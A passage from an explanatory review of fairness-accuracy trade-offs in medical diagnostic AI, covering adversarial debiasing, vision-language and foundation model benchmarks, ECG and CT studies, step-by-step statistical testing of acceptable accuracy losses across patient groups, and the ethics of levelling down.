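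Jones and colleagues prove that removing sensitive information cannot be both effective and harmless when training and test patients come from the same distribution. But a misleading association between age and disease in Boston may be absent in Hanoi, where a model that relies on it less would lose less accuracy.

In theory, class-conditional invariance still holds when disease rates change, but marginal invariance does not. Disease rates differed greatly between these collections, with "No finding" applying to 40% of the Boston images and 10% of the Stanford ones. Yet the marginal adversary did best in Yang's tests. Incomplete removal might explain this, but neither study is enough to confirm it, because Parikh and colleagues did not test any model at another hospital.

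Researchers could settle this by training models, in both versions, that remove progressively more group information. They would use strong probes to check how much remains among patients with the same diagnosis, then test every model unchanged at several hospitals. If regularisation explains the fairness gains, fairness at those hospitals should improve at first, then level off or get worse as removal becomes complete, whereas if the group information itself causes the unfairness, fairness should keep improving until none of that information is left.

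### Vision-language models on eight datasets

Newer work starts from large networks that have already learned from millions of images and captions. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, adapted one of these, CLIP, which diagnoses by checking which caption best fits an image. Their method, DualFairVL, exploits the captions to find the group information. It encodes one caption that names the disease and another that names the sensitive attribute, such as "male". The second gives a direction, s, for the attribute, and the method subtracts part of that direction from the disease caption. For a single direction, the share it subtracts is

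|s|² / (|s|² + 60)

For example, it removes half when |s|² = 60. Xia and colleagues tried other values for the constant, and smaller ones, which remove more, reduced both accuracy and fairness. On the image side, one branch learns the disease and another learns the attribute, and a penalty keeps them apart.

The DualFairVL study used eight datasets covering X-rays, skin images, retina photographs and another type of eye scan. Five were used to test the model on data from the same source as its training data. On all five, DualFairVL had a higher AUC and a smaller equalized-odds gap than ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. The most striking result was on PAPILA, a retina dataset with only 420 images, where the gap fell from 17.7 to 2.4 points. The test set was a fifth of those images, so a few patients could account for much of the change.

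The tests of one frozen model at a new site covered only X-rays and skin images. Each cell gives the AUC in percent, then the equalized-odds gap in points. The first two columns show a lighter form of fine-tuning with and without an adversary.

| Trained on → tested on | Light fine-tuning | With adversary | Full fine-tuning of CLIP | DualFairVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Stanford → Boston, sex | 75.0 / 9.1 | 74.2 / 7.4 | 75.8 / 8.0 | 78.4 / 4.6 |
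| X-rays, Stanford → Boston, race | 75.0 / 9.2 | 73.7 / 6.1 | 76.2 / 9.9 | 79.0 / 3.4 |
| Skin, HAM10000 → Barcelona, sex | 68.8 / 19.3 | 69.9 / 18.3 | 74.0 / 14.4 | 77.3 / 12.7 |
| Skin, HAM10000 → New York, sex | 73.5 / 15.2 | 73.5 / 13.8 | 80.7 / 10.4 | 84.2 / 5.6 |

The adversary narrowed the fairness gap in all four moves. It lowered the AUC by about 1 point on X-rays and not at all on skin images, which fits the pattern Yang and colleagues found. DualFairVL improved both the gap and the AUC.

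However, the X-ray test was mild. The gap was smaller in Boston than at Stanford with every method, and even without any fairness step, the sex gap for fully fine-tuned CLIP fell from 21.1 points at Stanford to 8.0 in Boston. Xia and colleagues do not report error rates for each group, so the reason is unclear. For instance, the gap would also be small if the model flagged few patients of either sex.

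The DualFairVL paper's tables also contain errors. Five sets of three figures appear twice, in the rows of different methods. For example, one method's AUC, equalized-odds gap and demographic parity gap for race at Stanford are identical to another method's for sex. None of the duplicated figures are in the table above, but the errors make the claim that DualFairVL beats every competitor less certain. The tables give averages of three runs, without confidence intervals or calibration results.

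### Benchmarks of medical foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 of them on 17 medical image datasets, nine for classification and eight for outlining organs or lesions. Gaps between groups were common, and their direction depended on the dataset. Among the classification models, AUC was higher for women on the Boston X-rays and on a Brazilian collection of retina photographs, but higher for men on two collections of eye scans for glaucoma. Models with very different training did better for the same sex on the same data. If the data largely determine which group is worse served, a model that serves women badly at one hospital may serve men badly at the next, and a correction learned at the first could make things worse there.

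Jin and colleagues also added fairness methods to fine-tuned models and averaged the resulting AUCs, in percent, over X-rays, skin images and eye scans.

| Model | Average | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 82.52 | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| With resampling | 83.27 | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
| With GroupDRO | 79.54 | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| With an adversary | 80.50 | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |

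The adversary cut the gap between women and men by two-thirds through levelling down, which lowered AUC by 3.2 points for women and 0.6 points for men. Resampling improved performance for both sexes but hardly changed the gap. These results come from models available in 2024, tested on data from the same source as their training data.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) examined assistants that describe X-rays in words. On the Boston collection, several general and medical models had small gaps between groups but performed far worse overall than the leading models. On a Spanish X-ray collection, the paper's fairness method narrowed the gaps while keeping performance close to that of the best model. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that keeping a model fair when the data change is a fundamental challenge, and that using a foundation model without local fine-tuning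 makes it harder.

The benchmarks are not fully independent because they share datasets. The Boston X-rays, the Stanford X-rays and the HAM10000 skin images all appear in MEDFAIR, in FairMedFM, in the DualFairVL tests and in the benchmark from *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*. A method could do well in all four partly because it suits those three datasets.

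### Heart recordings, CT and other signals

Most of the evidence on data other than standard images comes from single datasets. In *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, Patel, An and Chen (2026) predicted heart failure from the ECGs of 187,694 high-risk patients. They compared a small network trained from scratch with a foundation model whose representation they kept fixed. They measured performance with the C-index, which is like an AUC for how soon patients fall ill.

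| Model | C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Foundation model | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same design as the foundation model, trained from scratch | 0.789 | 0.055 |

The foundation model looks fairer because its gap between groups is smaller, but it scores 0.009 lower than the small network. The small network was better for White, Black and Asian patients, so a hospital that chose the model with the smaller gap would give all three groups worse predictions. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the difference in gaps was larger than expected by chance, and they used one cohort with no outside hospital.

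*FairHealth* (2026), a software library, directly tested removing information about sex from an ECG model. With standard training, the model flagged one sex only 23% as often as the other. Gradient reversal raised this to 71%, with an AUC of 0.847. The test used 4,367 recordings, a fifth of one public dataset. It compared how often each sex was flagged, so some of the original difference may reflect real differences in disease. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026), unlike the other two, tested its model on an external dataset. The model, which detects weak pumping of the heart, matched or beat an existing model in almost all age, sex and race groups, but the study applied no fairness method.

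On CT scans, *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) used an adversary to remove age and sex from a foundation model's representations, then predicted cancer within a year. The equalized-odds difference between age groups fell from 0.555 to 0.111. These figures are almost exactly 5/9 and 1/9, which suggests that one group had only nine patients with cancer and that the improvement came from about four patients.

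Two other studies use less common types of data. *FAST-CAD* (2025) diagnoses stroke without touching the patient and combines an adversary with GroupDRO. Its AUC fell by 7.4% on an external set of 860 people filmed at home with consumer cameras, and the worst group's AUC was 81.9%. This was a hard test because its main dataset relied on computer simulation. *FairTune* (2025) applied an adversary and other methods to pulse signals from three datasets, but to estimate heart rate rather than to make a diagnosis.

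### Where testing is thin

The studies discussed so far include far more tests on some types of data than on others, and they tested most fairness methods only on data from the source used for training.

| Kind of data | Fairness methods tested on the same source | Frozen models with a fairness method tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Many studies | Five outside collections for age and sex, but only Boston and Stanford for race |
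| Skin images | Several | Barcelona and New York, for sex only |
| Retina images | Several | None |
| Brain MRI | A few | One change of scanner strength, with 110 scans in the smaller set |
| CT | A few | None |
| ECG | One small test | None |
| Blood tests and vital signs | Several | Three English hospital trusts, for ethnicity |

In the COVID-19 screening study (last row), adversarial training narrowed the differences in sensitivity between ethnic groups at Oxford but hardly at all elsewhere.

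Fairness research is still at an early stage in some fields, such as fetal ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. In the 27 that tested their model at an outside centre, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven studies compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points. No study had tested a remedy prospectively, that is, on new patients with the method fixed in advance.

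Skin type matters most for skin images, but the skin-image tests at new sites in the table compare only men and women. *FairGen* (2026), which generates synthetic images to balance training data, found that only 10.6% of the images in its skin datasets showed dark skin. It also notes that no widely used benchmark covers several kinds of image and records patient characteristics consistently. Until one exists, hospitals will usually have to test a model's fairness across skin types or ethnic groups on their own patients.

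## How can a team test whether a small loss is acceptable?

A hospital team comparing a standard diagnostic model with a fairer one that looks slightly less accurate can work through six steps: check that the loss is real, estimate how many patients it affects, weigh missed cases against false alarms, set a limit on the loss and test against it, look for a way to get the same fairness with a smaller loss, and repeat the test at the site of use. The first three steps can use data left over from development. The fourth needs data from patients whose records were not used to train, tune or choose a model. The team also has to set the limit before it sees the results for these patients, because afterwards it could pick a limit that the model meets.

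### Step 1: Check that the loss is real

A test set is only a sample, and a different sample would give a different accuracy. If a model is right on a share p of n test patients, the standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Hou and colleagues' brain-scan study had 375 participants, so a 30% test set would have about 113. With an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 113), or 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 51% to 69%. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 9,200 test patients.

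Comparing two models is easier if the team tests both on the same patients. A blurred scan is hard for both models, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the result. If b patients are right only with the standard model and c only with the fairer one, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the two invented comparisons below, the standard model is right on 68 of 113 patients and the fairer one on 66.

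| | Right only with standard model | Right only with fairer model | Loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly agree | 4 | 2 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| The models often disagree | 21 | 19 | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |

Testing the models on two separate sets of 113 patients would give a standard error of 6.5 points, so pairing cuts the uncertainty by two-thirds in the first row but only slightly in the second. Even in the first row, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.5. (With so few disagreements the formula is rough, and an exact method such as McNemar's test is safer.)

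The measured accuracy difference depends on the training run as well as the choice of test patients. Suppose the choice of patients gives the difference a standard error of 1.0 point, and variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run of each method, the combined standard error is √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.8 points. Averaging five runs of each lowers it to √(1.0² + 1.5²/5) = 1.2 points. More runs cannot bring it below 1.0, because that part depends on the patients. Repeated runs help a team judge whether a method reduces accuracy. A hospital buying one finished model needs to know how that model performs, so its uncertainty comes only from the choice of patients.

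Results from one test set can be misleading. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) drew the fairness-accuracy curve of a single model twice, on two random sets of US defendants' records. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

The team then needs the same comparison for each group, because a good average is compatible with a very poor result in a subgroup. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

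lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

They apply the formula to a commercial chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in the studies they collected, where women made up 47% of patients. Sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, such as Asian patients in a typical dataset in their review, it could be zero. These extremes would occur only if as many of the missed patients as possible belonged to that group. The formula also assumes that the disease is equally common in all groups, because it uses each group's share of all patients instead of its share of sick patients.

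Ruling out such extremes takes many sick patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 139 sick patients in each group to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way. If 10% of those tested have the disease, that is about 1,400 people per group. The gap in sensitivity between two groups of this size is harder to measure, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. Of 21 datasets used to validate commercial tuberculosis detectors, 14 may have been too small to compare men and women.

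### Step 2: Count the patients

Percentages don't show how many people a change affects. Imagine a screening programme for 100,000 people, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B, where 5% of each group is sick. The hospital can keep its standard model or replace it with one of two fairer models, X and Z, with the same specificity.

| | Standard model | Model X | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 90% | 86% | 89% |
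| Sensitivity, group B | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Gap | 12 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Missed cases, group A (4,000 sick) | 400 | 560 | 440 |
| Missed cases, group B (1,000 sick) | 220 | 180 | 190 |
| Missed cases, total | 620 | 740 | 630 |

Model X closes two-thirds of the gap by raising sensitivity 4 points in group B and lowering it 4 points in group A. Because group A has four times as many sick people, the hospital would miss 40 fewer cases in B but 160 more in A, a net increase of 120. Model Z closes only a third of the gap, but the hospital would miss 30 fewer cases in B and 40 more in A, a net increase of 10.

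Overall accuracy falls by only 0.12 points with model X and 0.01 points with model Z, because 95,000 of the 100,000 people are healthy and their results stay the same. An abstract could truthfully describe the loss from model X as negligible.

The exchange also depends on how common the disease is in each group. If 20% of group B were sick instead of 5%, B would have 4,000 sick people, the same as A, and model X would miss 160 fewer cases in B and 160 more in A. The same model could therefore be a poor choice at one hospital and a reasonable one at another.

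The uncertainty from step 1 carries over to these counts. If the team measured the standard model's 78% sensitivity in group B on 100 sick patients, the 95% interval for missed cases would be about 140 to 300, so a difference of 40 could easily be due to chance. The team should report an interval for each count, preferably one based on the paired comparison.

### Step 3: Weigh missed cases against false alarms

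Models X and Z leave false alarms unchanged, but many remedies do not, and a hospital then needs a common scale for the two kinds of error. Net benefit provides one. It starts from the lowest risk, t, at which doctors would act, for instance by ordering a further test. Suppose they would just be willing to act at a risk of 5%. Of 20 patients with that risk, one is sick and 19 are healthy, so the doctors in effect accept 19 false alarms to catch one case. Each false alarm therefore counts as 1/19 of a case, or t / (1 − t) in general:

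net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people tested. At an assumed specificity of 90%, the three models each raise 9,500 false alarms. The last column adds a fourth option, keeping the standard model but lowering its threshold for group B alone. This raises group B's sensitivity to 82%, but also raises its false positive rate from 10% to 16%.

| Per 100,000 people | Standard model | Model X | Model Z | Standard model, lower threshold in B |
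|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 4,380 | 4,260 | 4,370 | 4,420 |
| False alarms | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 10,640 |
| False alarms, counted as cases (÷ 19) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 560 |
| Cases found minus that cost | 3,880 | 3,760 | 3,870 | 3,860 |
| Net benefit | 0.0388 | 0.0376 | 0.0387 | 0.0386 |

The lower threshold finds 40 more cases than the standard model but adds 1,140 false alarms, which count as 60 cases, so its net benefit is 20 cases lower. Which option is better depends on t. If doctors would act at a risk of 2%, they accept 49 false alarms per case, so the extra alarms count as only 23 cases and the lower threshold's net benefit is 17 cases higher. The two options are equal at 28.5 false alarms per case, a risk of about 3.4%. Because doctors may disagree about t, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds in a graph called a decision curve.

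Net benefit also reflects overestimated risk, which AUC can miss. If a model overestimates a group's risks, as Parikh and colleagues' fairer X-ray models did for women, a hospital that acts at a 5% risk will flag too many people in that group. The extra false alarms lower net benefit even when the ranking of patients, and therefore AUC, hasn't changed.

Using a single figure for the whole population assumes that catching a case is worth the same in each group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption reverses the decision. Each of two groups has 100,000 people, 50,000 of them sick. Doctors act when a patient's risk reaches 6.25%, so catching one case is worth 15 false alarms. The model finds 90% of cases in group 1 and 98% in group 2, with a specificity of 98%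 in both. The alternative is to treat everyone.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's advantage over treating everyone, in cases | −1,733 | +2,267 | +533 |
| Quality-of-life points gained per case caught | 60 | 45 | |
| Model's advantage in quality-of-life points | −104,000 | +102,000 | −2,000 |

The hospital should use the model if it judges by net benefit, but treat everyone if it judges by quality of life, because treatment helps group 1 more. Wang and colleagues show that this reversal can happen only when the groups' results conflict, as they do here. They recommend calculating net benefit for each group and treating a conflict as a warning. Other statisticians they cite advise starting with the whole population, because there is often too little data on each group to justify separate conclusions. A team can follow both recommendations by calculating net benefit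 for the whole population and for each group, and reporting how uncertain the group figures are.

Applying the warning to the screening example gives decision-makers a specific ratio to debate: the value of catching a case in group B relative to catching one in group A. Models X and Z both do better than the standard model in group B and worse in group A. Model Z is preferable to the standard model only if this ratio is at least 40/30 = 1.33, and model X only if it is at least 4. The ratio could be above 1 because treatment works better in group B, or because of an ethical view that its patients deserve priority.

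Net benefit has another limitation when comparing groups, because it ignores how much disease each group had to begin with. A hospital that treats nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even if one has five times as many sick people. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the disease rate back in:

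subgroup net benefit = 1 − disease rate + r × net benefit

Here r is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means the disease no longer burdens the group. They tested the measure on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British research database, using a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes and should join a prevention programme. They set t at 15% and r at 0.58. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

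| Ethnic group | No programme | Model that uses ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between White and Asian people narrowed by 48 units of benefit. A version without ethnicity as an input underestimated Asian people's risk and brought them 32 fewer units. Enrolling a random 5% of the population also narrowed the gap, by 25 units, but only by harming both groups with false alarms.

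Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also found a case in which a very small overall loss allowed a larger gain for the most deprived people. Their second model chose people for lung cancer scans, and they assumed that the health service could scan only 3% of the population. Among the best available policies, overall benefit varied by 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. They argue that the trade-off disappears without the limit on scans, because the service can then use whichever model is best for each group.

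### Step 4: Fix a margin and test against it

Because a small study can easily miss a loss that matters, a non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. The team first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The new model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above that limit. These invented results use a margin of 2 points of sensitivity:

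| Study | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval | Statistically significant loss? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.5 | −4.5 to +3.5 | No | No |
| Large | −0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| Very large | −1.5 | −1.9 to −1.1 | Yes | Yes |

The small study shows no significant loss, but it can't rule out a loss of 4 points. In the very large study, the new model is certainly worse but still passes with a 2-point margin, so whether the loss is acceptable depends on whether that margin was defensible.

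Drug researchers usually estimate how much better the established treatment is than a placebo, then decide how much of that advantage a new drug must keep, often at least half. Regulators expect the company to justify the allowed loss on clinical grounds and write it into the protocol before the trial starts. For a diagnostic model, the natural counterpart of the placebo is the care patients would get without the model. If doctors alone find 80% of cases in the screening example, the standard model's overall sensitivity of 87.6% is an advantage of 7.6 points, and keeping half of it allows a loss of 3.8 points.

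That margin would be too lax. It would allow 190 more missed cases among 5,000 sick people. Model X, which loses 2.4 points overall and misses 160 more cases in group A, would pass in a large enough study. The team can set a better margin by working backwards from step 2, deciding how many additional missed cases the hospital would accept for the expected gain and converting that number into points.

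A model can stay within the overall margin despite a severe loss in a small group, so the team needs a margin for each group. The team can also require a minimum gain in the worse-served group to justify the loss. For model Z, it might require a loss of no more than 2 points in group A and an improvement in group B with a confidence interval entirely above zero.

Whether model Z can meet these conditions depends on the size of the study. Suppose that, among all sick people in group A, model Z finds 2% whom the standard model misses and misses 3% whom the standard model finds. In group B, suppose these figures are 5% and 2%.

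| People tested | Sick, A / B | Change in A (95% interval) | Change in B (95% interval) | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 / 100 | −1 (−3.2 to +1.2) | +3 (−2.2 to +8.2) | No |
| 100,000 | 4,000 / 1,000 | −1 (−1.7 to −0.3) | +3 (+1.4 to +4.6) | Yes |

The true effect of model Z is the same in both rows. Requiring a model to pass in every group does not increase the chance of approving a bad model, but it makes rejecting a good one more likely, so the study needs enough patients in the smallest group. If that is impossible, the hospital doesn't know whether the loss is acceptable and should say so.

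The accuracy filters in fairness research are looser than most clinical margins would be. Yang and colleagues' 5% rule would allow an AUC to fall from 0.86 to 0.82, and Parikh and colleagues' 90% rule would allow a drop from 0.84 to 0.76. These filters are reasonable for choosing which models to study, but a hospital should not use them as limits on acceptable harm.

Small losses can also add up. If a developer updates a model every year and compares each version only with the last, five 1-point losses can each fall within a 2-point margin and together lower accuracy by 5 points. Comparing every version with the original standard model prevents this.

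### Step 5: Ask whether the loss was necessary

Even an accuracy loss within the margin is unnecessary if another method could achieve the same fairness with a smaller loss. A team can check this by estimating the best possible trade-off. Dehdashtian and colleagues built U-FaTE (Utility-Fairness Trade-Off Estimator) to do this. A neural network extracts features from the images, and a second stage uses an exact formula, instead of gradual training, to calculate the representation that depends most on the correct label and least on the sensitive attribute. Repeating this with many different weights on fairness traces the estimated trade-off curve.

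When predicting sex from photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute, the tool reached 96.2% accuracy with a 0.3-point gap in true positive rates. An adversarial method reached 93.4% accuracy with a 1.3-point gap, so it could have been both more accurate and fairer.

The estimated curve is approximate and could be too high or too low. Dehdashtian and colleagues calculated it from all the images in each dataset, holding none back for testing, so it may show better results than a model would achieve on new patients. They also say the method isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, which would make the curve too pessimistic. Some networks trained beforehand on other large image collections did beat it. A hospital can take a model far below the curve as a sign that a better method exists, and a model near it as a sign that further progress needs better data.

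Taufiq and colleagues put confidence intervals around the best achievable trade-off curve, so that a team can tell a poor method from an unlucky sample. They trained one network that takes the fairness weight as an additional input, which took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate models. They then used held-out data to calculate a range of fairness gaps for each level of accuracy. A method whose gap lies above the range is very likely to be worse than necessary. Across census records, defendants' records, face photographs and online comments, about 45% of the results from adversarial training lay above the range, compared with 2% for a simple fairness penalty with a separate model for each weight. The bottom of the range is less reliable because it depends on the single network being close to optimal, which Taufiq and colleagues checked by training two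 further models.

The newest approach needs no images and no new training. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the curve from each person's group and probability of being positive. They use the fact that the most accurate fair classifier simply applies a different threshold to each group. For equal true positive rates, the thresholds are

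1 / (2 − λ/a) for the better-served group and 1 / (2 + λ/b) for the other

where a and b are the shares of the whole population who are sick members of each group, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the screening example, a is 0.04 and b is 0.01. With λ = 0.005, the threshold rises from 50% to 53% in group A and falls to 40% in group B, so the correction moves the smaller group's threshold further. A computer can search for the λ that gives the desired gap and then read off the error rate.

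The estimated curve was at least as good as that of every method Sharma and colleagues compared, except one that aims at a different, looser limit. But the approach needs accurate probabilities, and if they come from a diagnostic model, the curve shows the best that can be done with that model's scores, not with the image itself. The approach also assumes that every patient's group is known, so a model that never receives the group may not be able to reach the curve. Finally, it counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, so a hospital that acts at a 5% risk would have to adapt it. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives a similar outer limit from estimated probabilities, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies how much limited data on each group distort such estimates.

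None of the experiments described here tested these tools on medical data, so a medical team should also compare the model directly with simpler remedies, such as balancing the training data, choosing the version with the best worst-group AUC, or setting separate thresholds. In the screening example, lowering group B's threshold results in 50 fewer missed cases than model Z and doesn't affect group A, but it requires knowing each patient's group and raises 1,140 more false alarms.

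A team can also test statistically whether a better model exists. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, let the analyst specify in advance the required change in accuracy for each group, which may be a small loss, and the required reduction in unfairness. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
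2. Use the first half to find a promising alternative, by any method.
3. Compare it with the current model on the second half, testing all the requirements together.
4. Repeat with new splits, seven times in their example, and accept the alternative only if the median p-value is below 0.025.

Repeating the test on different data splits and reporting the median guards against cherry-picking. An analyst who can choose among 14 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false success, has a better than even chance of finding at least one. Real splits reuse the same patients and so are not independent, but an analyst would be just as tempted to pick a favorable one. The median is much less likely to be favorable by chance.

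They applied the procedure to a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to pick the sickest 3% of patients for extra care. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The alternative algorithm predicted the number of chronic illnesses a patient would have. In the first split, the Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm had an average of 6.3 chronic illnesses and the White patients 5.1, so Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. With the alternative, both groups averaged 7.4, so the programme reached sicker patients in each group and the gap almost vanished. The hospital could have cut the disparity by 64% with no loss of accuracy in either group.

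This algorithm allocated care rather than diagnosing disease, and it improved largely because it was changed to predict illness instead of costs. This case shows how a trade-off can disappear when someone questions the model's target. A failed test is harder to interpret, because there may be too little data or the search for an alternative may have been too weak.

### Step 6: Repeat the test where doctors will use the model

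A model that passes these steps on one hospital's patients may fail at another hospital, since fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere in only some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. The new hospital should freeze the model and its thresholds, run it on current patients without showing doctors the results, and check each group against the same margins.

The size of the smallest group determines how long the trial takes. If the hospital wants 139 sick patients in group B, and B makes up 20% of patients with 5% of them sick, it needs about 13,900 patients in total. Several hospitals can reach that number sooner by pooling their results, if they use the same kind of equipment and check that their results agree.

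Missed cases are also hard to count. If only flagged patients get a confirmatory scan, the hospital won't find the cases the model missed. In the screening example, it would confirm 780 cases in group B and record a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 78%. Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients corrects this, but the estimate is imprecise. In group B, 1,000 such scans would find about 13 of the missed cases, and chance variation in that number would leave the estimated sensitivity anywhere between about 70% and 89%. Following patients' records for a year or two can add cases that the sample missed.

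The team should decide beforehand what to do if the fairer model fails locally, such as returning to the standard model or resetting the thresholds. It also needs to repeat the check whenever the scanner or patient population changes.

### Report enough for others to check

Two reporting guidelines cover this kind of study, TRIPOD+AI for clinical prediction models and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy that use AI. According to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 11 of TRIPOD+AI's 27 items urge developers to consider underserved groups. A team that has taken the steps above can follow the intent of both guidelines by publishing the margin, the date it was set, and, for each group, the number of sick and healthy patients and how many of each the model flagged. Readers can then use these counts to calculate accuracy and fairness for themselves.

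Published studies rarely report the results by patient group that a team needs for this test. A June 2026 review by Walston and colleagues covered 545 studies that tested 252 commercially available AI products for radiology. Of those studies, 392 reported at least one of patients' sex, age, and race or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the product's results for those groups.

| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies that also gave results by group |
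|---|---|---|
| Sex (453 studies where the comparison applies) | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Walston and colleagues note that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, or the European CE mark, shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe for each group of patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the public documents on 20 products approved in Japan. None gave complete information on sex, age and ethnicity for the patients in the product's standalone tests, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Reporting is also incomplete outside radiology. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of AI studies in leading eye journals from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex or gender, and 35.8% reported their race,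 ethnicity or ancestry.

Walston and colleagues found no sign that newer radiology studies were more likely to report results by group, or that manufacturer sponsorship made a difference. Their search ended in November 2024, too early to show whether the new guidelines have helped.

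## Who should decide, and by what principle?

A hospital can measure how many patients a fairer model would help and how many it would harm, but those measurements can't determine whether the exchange is right. Suppose the hospital can choose among four versions of a diagnostic model, all with the same number of false alarms. Groups A and B each include 1,000 sick patients.

| | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Total | Gap in sensitivity |
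|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 900 | 780 | 1,680 | 12 points |
| Narrowing model | 850 | 830 | 1,680 | 2 points |
| Parity model | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 points |
| Widening model | 930 | 790 | 1,720 | 14 points |

The narrowing model detects 50 more cases than the current one in group B and 50 fewer in group A. Whether the hospital should switch depends on what it thinks fairness should achieve.

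### Equal error rates as an aim in itself

The usual case for equal error rates is that misclassifying one group's members more often puts them at an unfair disadvantage, as *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) explains. Strict egalitarians go further and hold that equality is good in itself. On this view, nobody deserves a less reliable test than anyone else, so the hospital should choose the parity model.

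But the parity model finds fewer cases than the narrowing model in both groups, 50 fewer in A and 30 fewer in B. Philosophers call this problem the levelling down objection. In an extreme example, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they value people's welfare as well as equality. They can still argue that inequality has bad effects, for example that people who know a test works worse for them may feel like second-class patients. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell reply in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down can make this injury worse. They cite, among other examples, Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The US Supreme Court allowed this in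 1971. The closure treated Black and white residents equally, but it still left Black residents without a pool and showed them that the city would rather lose its pools than share them.

### The critique of levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues do not object to every loss for the better-served group. They illustrate the distinction with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers could close the gap in two steps:

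1. They reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those about whom the model is least certain. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, so at some point the developers have to stop.
2. If a gap remains, they reclassify some white patients from high to low risk.

The first step has a drawback but helps Black patients. The second helps nobody, and it causes some white patients to miss the follow-up that would have found their cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues would accept a loss for one group only if it is necessary to improve results for another.

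The parity model fails this test. The narrowing model passes only if no available model finds 830 cases in group B while finding more than 850 in group A. A hospital can investigate whether such a model exists by comparing the narrowing model with simpler remedies.

One proposed alternative to equal rates is a minimum rate that every group must reach. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% in each group, the current and widening models fail because they reach only 78% and 79% in group B. The parity and narrowing models pass, and the hospital can choose the narrowing model because it finds more cases. Lowering group A's sensitivity would not help the hospital meet the requirement.

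They demonstrated the idea on US census records by adjusting the decision threshold separately for men and women. This raised the share of women with a positive prediction to the men's level without changing the men's share. The demonstration used the training data. For a given gap, this approach usually loses more overall accuracy than ordinary parity methods. In a hospital, the extra false alarms from a lower threshold would fall on the group that the change is meant to help. A minimum rate also permits large gaps above it, since rates of 95% in one group and 81% in the other would meet an 80% requirement.

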